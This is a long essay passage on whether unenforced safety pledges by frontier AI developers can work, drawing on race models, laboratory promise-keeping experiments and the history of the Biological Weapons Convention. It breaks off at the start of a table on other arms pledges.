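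Mutual safety is better than mutual recklessness if the risk is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent here. But when developers copy whoever does well, safe conduct prevails only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between these two thresholds, most developers are unsafe even though safe conduct is collectively best. The game is a prisoner's dilemma from 33 to 67 percent and a stag hunt from 67 to 78 percent. Even in the stag hunt, a developer needs high confidence in its rival to choose safety. At a risk of 70 percent, it would have to be 82 percent sure that its rival would be safe.

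Han and colleagues then let developers pledge safety before the race. A pledge takes effect only if both make it. There are five types of developer:

- One pledges, keeps its word and punishes a partner that doesn't.
- One pledges and keeps its word but leaves punishment to others.
- One pledges and is unsafe anyway.
- One refuses to pledge and is unsafe.
- One refuses to pledge but is safe.

Punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. It also slows the punisher, by 0.3 in one version and by 1 in another. When the punisher loses only 0.3, developers that pledge and punish become the most common type in the lower part of the problem region, and developers that are safe without a pledge become the most common in the upper part. When the punisher loses 1, some cheats remain, but unsafe conduct is still rarer across most of the region than it would be without pledges. Punishment by an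 outside institution has similar effects, though a weaker penalty is less effective.

Pledges work here partly because they are conditional. Developers who pledge act safely only with a partner who has also pledged, and they race against anyone who refuses, so a developer gains little by refusing.

In the model, unsafe development is the better outcome for everyone when the risk of disaster is below 33 percent, and Han and colleagues see it as an advantage of pledges that unsafe developers can refuse them. But that threshold depends on who a disaster harms. In the model, it harms only the reckless winner, which loses only its winnings. If a disaster also harmed rivals and the public, society should prefer safety over a much wider range of risks.

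### If nobody notices the breach

In Han and colleagues' model, every breach is detected. If breaches went undetected, a developer that pledged falsely to an honest partner would get 60 instead of 50, and the partner would get nothing. The payoffs would then be the same as in the table above, and unsafe conduct would prevail as if nobody had pledged. Developers that refused to pledge would still reveal themselves, but they would do better to pledge falsely.

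Attaching a cost to the pledge doesn't help. Han and colleagues include one, but it is the same for honest and dishonest developers. In the table, a liar gains 30 by being matched with a trusting partner instead of a racing one, while an honest developer gains only 20 from a partner that keeps its word. A cost high enough to deter liars would already have deterred honest developers.

Detection doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose a cheat has some chance of being caught early, in which case it loses the race. With a 60 percent risk of disaster, cheating an honest partner is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above about 17 percent. With a 40 percent risk, cheating is worth 90 instead of 60, so the chance has to be above 44 percent. Inspectors therefore need to catch a larger share of cheats when the risk of disaster is lower. Even then, each developer must believe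 the other is honest, because a developer that expects to be cheated would rather race.

### Progress that rivals see too late

Rivals may also discover a breach, but only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how this delay affects restraint. Two firms can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Firms that pace themselves advance exactly as fast as safety research and run no risk.

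Suppose first that the firms can see each other's progress. If the danger is low, they race, because they value the growth they would give up by slowing down more than the safety they would gain. If the danger is high, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. In between, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. The firms in the model can't send each other messages, but a pledge would have the best chance of changing behavior in this middle range.

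Suppose that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time, until the firm deploys them. A firm that secretly races during that time builds a lead that its rival can no longer close, even by racing as soon as it finds out. In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects the other to respond to racing by racing too, so restraint survives only if the delay is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for the longest delay. The table applies it to the profit and discount rates in one of their examples, with safety research moving at half the maximum speed and a constant risk of disaster whenever safety research is behind AI. A "year" here is the time a firm would need to double its profits when racing against a stationary rival.

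| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which both firms can pace |
|---|---|
| Under 16% | They race even without a delay |
| 19% | 3 months |
| 24% | 1 year |
| 27% | 21 months |
| Over 29% | Any delay |

The exact figures mean little because the example assumes very impatient firms, which value profits a year away at about a third of today's. But the figures do show that restraint is sensitive to both risk and secrecy. If two companies' estimates of the risk differ by a few percentage points, one may tolerate a three-month delay that the other would not.

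Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through embedded evaluators. Such commitments would allow restraint under a wider range of conditions but wouldn't guarantee it, since mutual racing remains stable whatever the delay.

### One pledge among three companies

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a single company's restraint would achieve. In the model, three identical companies each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A faster company has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research, which increases the danger to all three.

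Gan's model assumes that racing companies spend 50 percent of their computing on capabilities, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. The 75 percent figure comes from a published scenario. When Gan assumes 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers the chance to 4 percent.

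In Gan's model, if one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule and its rivals know it, they slow down too, but only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If the rivals stayed at 50 percent, the chance would be about 61 percent under the model's equations. So most of the benefit comes from the company's own restraint, and its rivals' response adds only about 4 percentage points. A promise that rivals couldn't check would presumably add less.

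When one company holds back, its rivals may speed up. With three companies, a small act of restraint slows the others only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without winning it. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much. A pledge by all the companies to follow the common rule wouldn't hold, because each could gain by going faster. Two racing companies would use 11 percent of their computing for capabilities, three would use 50 percent, and four would use 95 percent, the model's maximum.

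Gan also considers the White House accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. The accord sets no limit on speed. If its audits led every company to raise the share of computing used for safety research from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would race harder in response. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, but the same safety effort under a common rule would lower it to 4 percent.

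### Leaders and followers

The companies in Gan's model are identical, and the developers in Han and colleagues' race start out identical, but real developers differ in money, chips and talent. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, adds that most existing models assume the winner takes all, although companies might share safety research or even profits. Gan's contest is milder, since a company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize only 55 percent of the time.

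Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for a leader and a follower. In the equilibrium with pacing, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may pause to let the follower catch up, but only if safety research is not too far behind. Otherwise the leader keeps racing, holding its lead and accepting the danger. This suggests that a promise to pause is more plausible from a leading company than from one that is behind. The players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took more risks when they trailed, though that finding came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

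In two other recent models, unequally informed companies can warn each other of dangers instead of making promises. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026), each of two companies has its own system for detecting danger and can share the evidence. But the recipient may suspect the sender of exaggerating, so even strong evidence can fail to lead them to act together. Warnings are most credible when the recipient can almost verify the evidence itself.

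Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, assumes that the evidence is verifiable and finds a different problem. A warning about a dangerous capability also reveals the sender's progress, which may lead a rival to make its next investment sooner. Still, if the sender's only reason to speak is to prevent an accident that would harm both, voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk, because the sender would keep quiet if a warning would increase it. Outside rewards for reporting can remove this guarantee. Pledges can reveal information in the same way, since a company that promises to pause because its newest model is dangerous also tells competitors that such a model can be built.

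## Do people in experiments keep promises no one enforces?

People do not always behave like the developers in the race models, who drift toward whichever strategy earns the highest payoff, so that a promise nobody checks soon loses its value. Since the 1950s, researchers have had volunteers, mostly students, play similar games for small sums of money, and have let some of them talk first. Nothing forces the players to keep their promises, and most of the experiments described here kept partners anonymous.

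### Stag hunts with a message

Charness recruited 252 people in Barcelona, mostly undergraduates, to test Aumann's claim that a promise to cooperate in a stag hunt conveys no information. In one version, two players who cooperated earned 90 pesetas each, and two who played safe earned 70 each. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned 10 and the other player earned 80. So even a player who planned to play safe had a motive to promise cooperation.

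In the main treatment, one player in each pair wrote down an intended move before either player chose. About 95 percent of these messages promised cooperation, and 94 percent of the players who sent such a promise kept it. In another treatment, the sender had to choose a move before writing the message, and everyone knew this. Most senders still promised to cooperate, but only 57 percent of those who did had chosen to cooperate. The six groups of six players also differed widely, with two cooperating nearly always and two soon almost never. In theory the order should not matter, but Charness suggests that choosing first drew attention to the sender's motive for lying. Amodei's announcement also came after the decision, so rivals who reason like these students might discount it.

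Talk was much less effective in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997). In Manchester, 160 people played ten rounds each, always against a new opponent. In half of the sessions, both players first announced their intentions simultaneously by computer. In a neutral game, playing safe earned 800 points whatever the opponent did, so nobody gained by lying. In an "Aumann game", playing safe earned 900 points against a cooperator and 700 otherwise, so a player who planned to play safe gained if the opponent cooperated. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in both games. But when both had promised, both kept their word 93 percent of the time in the neutral game and only 25 percent of the time in the Aumann game.

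The table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Experiment | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Charness, message before choice | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, choice before message | 16% | 38% |
| Clark and colleagues, neutral game | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, Aumann game | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Charness, rerun of Clark and colleagues' Aumann game | not tested | 84% |

The motive for lying may not explain the whole gap in Manchester, because the Aumann game also required more confidence in the opponent, 87.5 percent instead of 80 percent. However, Charness found almost no difference between games that required 67 percent and games that required 88 percent.

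It is harder to explain why the same payoffs led to 18.5 percent cooperation in Manchester and 84 percent in Barcelona. In Barcelona only one player sent a message, on paper, and Charness suggests that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret. The two groups of students may also have expected different things of each other. Each pattern was self-sustaining, because players in Barcelona kept their promises often enough to make both believing and keeping a promise profitable. So many players in Manchester broke theirs that the most profitable strategy was to promise cooperation and then choose the safe option.

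Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which players had no motive to lie, because a player who chose the safe option did better if the opponent chose it too. Players mostly kept their agreements, but only about half of the announcements promised cooperation, and play settled on the safe option. Honest communication didn't help much because many players apparently preferred to use it to secure the safe option's 900 points each rather than try for the 1,000 each that cooperation paid.

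### When cheating pays

Eighteen of Charness's participants played a prisoner's dilemma instead, where a player could earn 120 pesetas rather than 90 by cheating a cooperator. In 79 percent of cases, senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those promises was true. Few receivers believed them, and both players cooperated in only 2 percent of pairs. Charness did not run this game without messages, so promises may have helped a little, but they clearly did not help much.

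Other researchers have had better results with dilemmas of this kind. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect of communication and found that it raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a typical participant who could communicate was more cooperative than 84 percent of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages, which may partly explain why Charness's written promises failed. Communication also helped more in larger groups.

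Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied promises about a shared resource, such as a fishery. Each player divided tokens between a safe investment and the resource, which returned less per token as the group put more into it. Without communication, players overused the resource badly. Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reports that groups with 10 tokens per player captured 37 percent of the possible gain from the resource, while groups with 25 captured −3 percent, slightly worse than if they had left it alone.

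The researchers then let some groups talk, once or repeatedly. Other groups could only penalize each other, and a third set could talk once and then penalize each other. Ostrom concluded that the experiments contradict the common assumption that users of a shared resource won't cooperate unless an outside authority makes them. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a later experiment she helped run, in which talking did more good than penalties.

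However, these groups could often see how much of the resource was left, even when they couldn't tell who had taken it. In another commons experiment, groups that could talk had more trouble developing effective rules when members knew less about each other's actions. Talk may therefore work better when combined with monitoring, which is a problem for promises about secret conduct.

### Promises about hidden conduct

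Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed a game in which nobody could prove that a promise had been broken. An investor chose whether to trust an agent. If the investor refused, both got $5. An agent who was trusted could take $14 and leave the investor nothing, or act honestly, take $10 and have a die rolled. The die roll gave the investor $12 unless it came up one, in which case the investor got nothing. An investor who got nothing therefore couldn't be sure that the agent had cheated.

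The experiment involved 230 pairs in Santa Barbara, California, each playing once. When agents could send the investor a note first, the share who acted honestly rose from 44 to 67 percent. In a version that paid both players $7 if the investor refused, that share rose from 25 to 49 percent. Notes from investors to agents made no significant difference.

Of the agents who promised to be honest, 79 percent were, compared with 33 percent of those who made no promise. Part of this difference may exist because agents who already meant to be honest were more willing to promise. But agents couldn't choose whether the experimenters allowed notes, so the increases of 23 and 24 percentage points are better evidence that promising changed what people did.

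The agents might still have been trying to impress the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports statistically indistinguishable results when the experiment was repeated with a double-blind procedure. But being seen by the partner may matter somewhat, since cooperation in a similar game was about 10 percent higher when the partner could observe any cheating.

The wording also mattered. The agents had written their own notes, some of them playful and one with a poem. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), agents could send only a bare promise or nothing, and they behaved much as if no messages were possible. A bare promise was enough in Barcelona, where most players wanted to cooperate if their partner did, but apparently not when players could earn more by cheating. A company's signature on a shared text such as the White House accord looks more like the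 bare promise than the personal note.

### Guilt or attachment to one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain promise-keeping by guilt aversion, a dislike of giving people less than they expect. Suppose an agent believes that the investor is 80 percent confident of honest treatment. Honest treatment is worth $10 on average, so the investor expects $8, and cheating would disappoint the investor by that amount. If the agent feels 60 cents' worth of guilt for each dollar of disappointment, cheating costs $4.80 in guilt and gains only $4, so the agent stays honest. If the investor is only 40 percent confident, the guilt falls to $2.40 and the agent cheats. In general, an agent with guilt g per dollar who puts the investor's confidence at t stays honest if

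14 − 10gt < 10, or gt > 0.4.

On this account, a promise works by raising t, so it wouldn't restrain someone who thought nobody believed it. If people instead care about keeping their word for its own sake, even a promise that everyone doubts could restrain the person who made it. The difference matters a great deal for promises that rivals can't check, because rivals have good reason to doubt them.

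Agents who acted honestly tended to think that investors expected more of them. But this doesn't show that the belief made them honest, since honest people may assume that others expect honesty from them.

Vanberg (2008) separated the two motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* He had 192 students in Jena, Germany, exchange short computer messages in pairs. The computer then picked one member of each pair to make the agent's choice from the earlier game, with euros in place of dollars. In half the pairs, it also switched that person to a new partner. The choosers knew about the switch and could read what someone else had promised the new partner. The new partners didn't know about the switch, so their confidence couldn't depend on whether the chooser was the person who had made the promise.

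If people kept promises only because they felt guilty about disappointing others' expectations, choosers should have honored a stranger's promise as often as their own. The results below are for choosers who had promised their original partner to act honestly.

| Partner at the time of the choice | Acted honestly | Average estimate of the partner's confidence, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original partner | 73% | 0.80 |
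| New partner, promised honesty by someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| New partner, promised nothing | 52% | 0.62 |

When a stranger had made the partner a promise, choosers thought the partner was more confident, but they hardly changed their behavior. They did change it when they had made the promise themselves, even though they thought the partner was about as confident as in the first case. Vanberg concludes that people value keeping their promises for its own sake.

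This conclusion rests on only six sessions. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, also object that Vanberg tested informal agreements, not one-sided promises. His players usually promised each other the same thing, and people may feel more bound by a promise when they have received one in return. If so, his result applies better to a joint accord than to a unilateral pledge like Amodei's. The bare-promise experiment also mainly supported guilt aversion, so neither motive can be ruled out yet.

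### An arms race in the laboratory

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, had 228 students in Melbourne play an arms race game in pairs. The players earned money from lotteries over 12 rounds and could buy one "rocket" per round for one Australian dollar. For another $1.50, the player with more rockets could wipe out the other's past earnings and most of the future ones. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both. Striking cost money and earned none, so players who cared only about their own earnings, and knew their opponents did too, would never have bought a rocket.

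Players spent about $7 each on average, whether or not they could see each other's rockets. But a strike occurred in 45 percent of pairs when arsenals were visible and in only 10 percent when they were hidden. Players usually struck as soon as they saw that they were ahead, whereas striking without seeing the other's arsenal risked mutual ruin. When one player started with half a rocket more than the other, the strike rate rose to 70 percent. Adding profitable trade to this unequal game lowered it to 27 percent.

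Secrecy makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but secrecy was safer in this experiment because a lead was useful only for attacking. For AI companies, a lead may be worth having even if nobody attacks. The experiment shows that fear alone can sustain a costly race, but it doesn't show whether a promise not to buy rockets would have reduced spending, because the students couldn't communicate.

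### From students to companies

Vanberg's choosers gave up four euros by acting honestly. A frontier developer might give up a large part of its market, and none of these experiments tested a temptation that large. A company that keeps a costly promise may also lose ground to its competitors, a risk the students didn't face.

Companies also deal with each other for years, while most of the students met each partner once. Repeated contact gives a company a reputation to protect, but it doesn't guarantee that public promises help. *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers played a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end. Some forms of communication had no effect on cooperation or reduced it. The researchers were surprised to find that cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to a move.

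In all of these experiments, individuals made the final choice, even when they had discussed it as a group. In a company, one person may announce a pledge, a committee may interpret it and engineers may carry it out. If mainly the person who made a promise feels bound by it, as Vanberg's results suggest, most of the people who have to keep a corporate pledge may feel little obligation. The same may be true of a new chief executive who inherits a predecessor's promise. But Vanberg's participants inherited promises from strangers, whereas an executive acts for the same company as the predecessor and may feel bound on its behalf.

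Face-to-face contact was the most effective form of communication in Balliet's review. Leaders of frontier developers can meet in person, but the public and most employees only read the pledges they publish. A conversation between two executives might create a stronger obligation than the document they later sign, but that obligation would apply only to those two, and only while they remain in their jobs.

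## What did the Biological Weapons Convention change?

Participants in these experiments risked a few dollars or euros on a promise, but governments have risked far more on the Biological Weapons Convention, in which nearly every country promises never to make weapons from germs or toxins. The convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect on March 26, 1975. It had no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped write it, secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history for the next 17 years.

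### What the convention bans

Members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office. They must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and may not transfer them to others. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of such weapons.

The ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to make a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and it may keep only the kinds and amounts of biological agents that its peaceful work justifies.

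Britain proposed the convention, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final wording. They removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification (Leitenberg 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). The convention sets no penalties. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union, a permanent member, could veto any investigation.

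The Soviet and American governments both had reasons to accept a ban without inspections. Soviet leaders had long regarded foreign inspectors as spies, and by the end of 1971 they were planning a program that inspectors might have found. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, partly because officials doubted their military value. If those officials were right, a cheater would gain little, and a ban without inspections might still discourage other countries from starting weapons programs.

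### Nixon went first

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". He added toxins in February 1970. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the American program had just come to fruition after 25 years of work. By the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stockpile and was converting its weapons facilities, though it continued to study defenses against biological attack.

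Nixon decided to renounce the U.S. offensive biological weapons program more than two years before anyone signed the convention, so the convention can't have caused his decision. The prospect of a treaty may have contributed, since Britain had presented its draft that July and Nixon endorsed it when he announced the decision. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013), which summarizes a case study, attributes the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Britain had also given up its program before the treaty existed.

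The treaty may have made the American decision more durable. Without it, a later president could have reversed Nixon's policy with a memorandum. After the Senate unanimously approved the convention in December 1974, restarting the program would have meant breaking or leaving a treaty. In January 1976, the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified that they were complying. Nobody can measure this effect, because no later president is known to have wanted the weapons back.

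### The Soviet expansion

The Soviet government had decided to expand its program before it signed the convention. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the very end of 1971, about three months before the signing ceremony. The Soviet Union was therefore already dishonest when it signed, rather than tempted to cheat later. It resembled the very tough government in Baliga and Sjöström's model, which says Dove and arms anyway.

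The Soviet program dated from 1928 and had stagnated by the late 1960s. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, recalled that the military command had considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, helped revive it. Soviet biology was far behind the West because the state had suppressed genetics until 1964, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the quickest way to pay for catching up. He supposedly said the party would not fund ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is unsure whether the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential advocate of the expansion. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military side of the program, argued for the expansion within the General Staff.

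A secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, which looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but reported to the Soviet General Staff. Together with the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, it operated 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) puts the workforce at 65,000. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production and together could begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its bombers could not reach the mainland United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the likely targets were Europe and China.

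The convention did affect how the Soviet Union ran this program. Because the work was about to become illegal, officials classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons, and very few people in the government knew about it. The Soviet Union also had to give up deterrence, since a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. Zilinskas thinks planners valued surprise more than deterrence.

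### What Soviet planners believed

The United States disarmed with unusual openness. Reporters watched it dispose of its weapons, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. A tour could confirm that weapons work had stopped in those buildings, but the Americans could have moved it elsewhere, and Soviet officials claimed that universities and private companies had taken it over.

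American agencies had made this suspicion more plausible. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

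It is unclear how much harm the messages did. According to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggested in their book that false American stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists had convinced him that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the stories influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made but not whether it had a program.

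Soviet officials' beliefs probably varied with their rank. The KGB told scientists in the program, at briefings they were required to attend, that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Some scientists found these briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services, who saw the raw reports, knew the Americans had stopped. But military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals win funding, and officials lower down had little basis to dispute its claims. In 1970, a US Army journal also published a lead article on "ethnic weapons", germs or toxins that would harm some races more than others. A similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the government approved, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers read the American one the same way.

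### An outbreak and a defector

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages, and dozens of people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant but had no right under the convention to visit the site. The Soviet government soon closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

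Western governments learned the scale of the program from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the program. Their leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew of it.

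In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted under American pressure that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program. Another senior Biopreparat scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected that year. In September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories, but in 1996 the three countries abandoned negotiations over the visits. The laboratories were still closed when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. By then the Russian government had withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

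### Programs in other countries

American officials long said that four countries had offensive programs when they signed the convention and that ten had them by 1989. A.T. Still University repeats these figures, though its list of the ten names China twice. Open sources suggest a somewhat lower peak of possibly eight active programs in 1990, up from none in 1920. They support claims that 23 countries had, probably had or possibly had a program in the past century. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts at least 12. The estimates differ partly because most programs were small, crude and secret, and many were short-lived.

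By any of these counts, the convention did not stop biological weapons from spreading in its first fifteen years. But some of the suspected countries had not fully committed to it. Israel had never signed, and Egypt and Syria had signed but not ratified. Iraq signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, and by then it had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. South Africa more clearly broke its promise. It ratified the convention in 1975, and its apartheid government began a secret chemical and biological weapons program in 1981.

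The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, found no public reports of any country maintaining a large biological weapons program. It also noted that the United States could not confirm that past illegal programs had ended. The lack of reports is somewhat reassuring, but Western intelligence agencies badly underestimated the Soviet program even while looking for it.

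Uncertainty also makes it hard for honest countries to clear themselves. From 1949 the Soviet Union accused the United States of using biological weapons around the world, most famously in the Korean War, and Leitenberg concludes that the Soviets fabricated every accusation. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because it believed Iraq still had biological weapons, but found none.

### Why most countries refrained

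Most countries have never had a biological weapons program, and perhaps the simplest explanation is that germs make poor weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. These doubts would explain why the United States gave up its biological weapons but kept its nuclear ones. Some Soviet officers also thought nuclear weapons had made germs unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case.

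But their opponents won the argument. The former Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to see the war plans, though many believed China was the target. Zilinskas infers that planners could have seen a use for smallpox or plague against the survivors of a nuclear war, and for other germs against airfields and ports that the army wanted to capture intact. The prospect of engineering antibiotic-resistant strains would have made such uses more attractive. Countries that refrain only because the weapons are unreliable may reconsider if the weapons improve.

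Moral aversion to such weapons is older than the convention. In 1938 the Soviet defense chief, Kliment Voroshilov, declared that his country was "fully prepared" to use poison gas and germs against any enemy that used them first. Other Soviet leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only ruthless capitalist states had such weapons. The stigma affected what Soviet leaders were willing to admit but didn't stop them from building the weapons. It may have influenced their scientists more, since the KGB briefings suggest that somebody thought the scientists needed a justification for their work.

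The treaty's influence is hard to separate from these other motives, since countries that never wanted biological weapons gave up nothing by signing. The convention may still have helped officials win arguments against weapons programs inside their own governments. UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits it with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than 50 years (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

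### Would inspectors have helped?

Members spent years negotiating a protocol that would have added verification to the convention by requiring them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. In 2001 the United States refused to support it, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose secrets of American companies and biodefense laboratories. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that talks on verification have largely stalled since then. Some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible, because the same equipment can make medicines and weapons.

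The Soviet program suggests that this objection is weaker for large programs than for small ones. Inspectors can't read a scientist's intentions, but they can recognize a bomb designed to scatter germs, and the Soviets would have struggled to give a convincing civilian explanation for all 40 to 50 facilities. After the Soviet collapse, the United States and the European Union paid to convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites. Foreigners gained access and could confirm that the sites were doing legitimate civilian work. However, these hosts were cooperating, and the military laboratories stayed closed.

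Iraq did not cooperate with the UN inspectors who arrived in 1991. Although they had far broader powers than the protocol would have provided, they still needed about four years to make the government admit to an offensive program. A small program in a country that had not just lost a war would have been even harder to expose. But inspectors might deter cheating even if they were not certain to detect it, as in the race model of Han and colleagues, provided that detection leads to a penalty. The Soviet Union continued its program for about two years after the British and American governments confronted it.

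In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* points out that this followed more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Russia called the proposal "brilliant". By December, Fluegel had seen no further action from Washington. AI could, for example, search public information for hints of a hidden program. Fluegel reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but that none expects it to close the verification gap by itself.

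Verification is also one of seven topics before a working group due to report to a conference of the convention's members in 2027. Only five days of negotiation remained after the group's August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed sharply about controls on transferring biological materials and technology. When the group met again on December 7, Guterres told it that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance.

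### Kept, caused and believed

As far as anyone knows, the United States and Britain have kept their promise. The Soviet Union and South Africa broke theirs. For most other members there is no public evidence of a breach, which is weaker than evidence that they complied.

The convention did not cause the American and British renunciations or prevent the Soviet expansion. The best test of whether it restrained anyone is a member that came to want the weapons after joining. The United States may have had a reason to want them after learning in 1989 that its main rival had been cheating on a vast scale, but it is not known to have restarted its program. However, it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its rival was collapsing, so it might have made the same choice without a treaty. The convention more clearly affected how governments responded to the discovery. It let Britain and the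 United States demand that the Soviet Union keep its promise, although the demand did not succeed while Gorbachev was in power.

The United States had already begun to disarm before the Soviet Union signed, so the Soviet signature did not cause it to do so. The signature may have made Western governments less inclined to prepare for an attack. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for the livestock and crop diseases in the Soviet arsenal, but Soviet secrecy could explain this just as well as trust in the treaty.

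If Soviet leaders thought the Americans were lying when they promised to stop, they may have expanded their own program out of fear, like players in a stag hunt who don't trust each other. If they knew the Americans had stopped, they were either exploiting a rival's restraint or would have armed whatever the rival did. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and would continue their massive military programs, which fits the second explanation better. Some lower-ranking officials seem to have been sincerely afraid, partly because others had exaggerated intelligence to protect budgets. More convincing proof of American restraint might have reassured them, but it would not have removed Ovchinnikov's need for research money.

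## Which other arms pledges held without inspection?

The Soviet Union could hide its biological weapons for so long partly because a germ laboratory looks much the same from outside whatever it is making. Governments have also made pledges without inspection about activities that are easier to observe. The four pledges below differ in how much rivals could see.

| Pledge | What rivals could see | What they took on trust |
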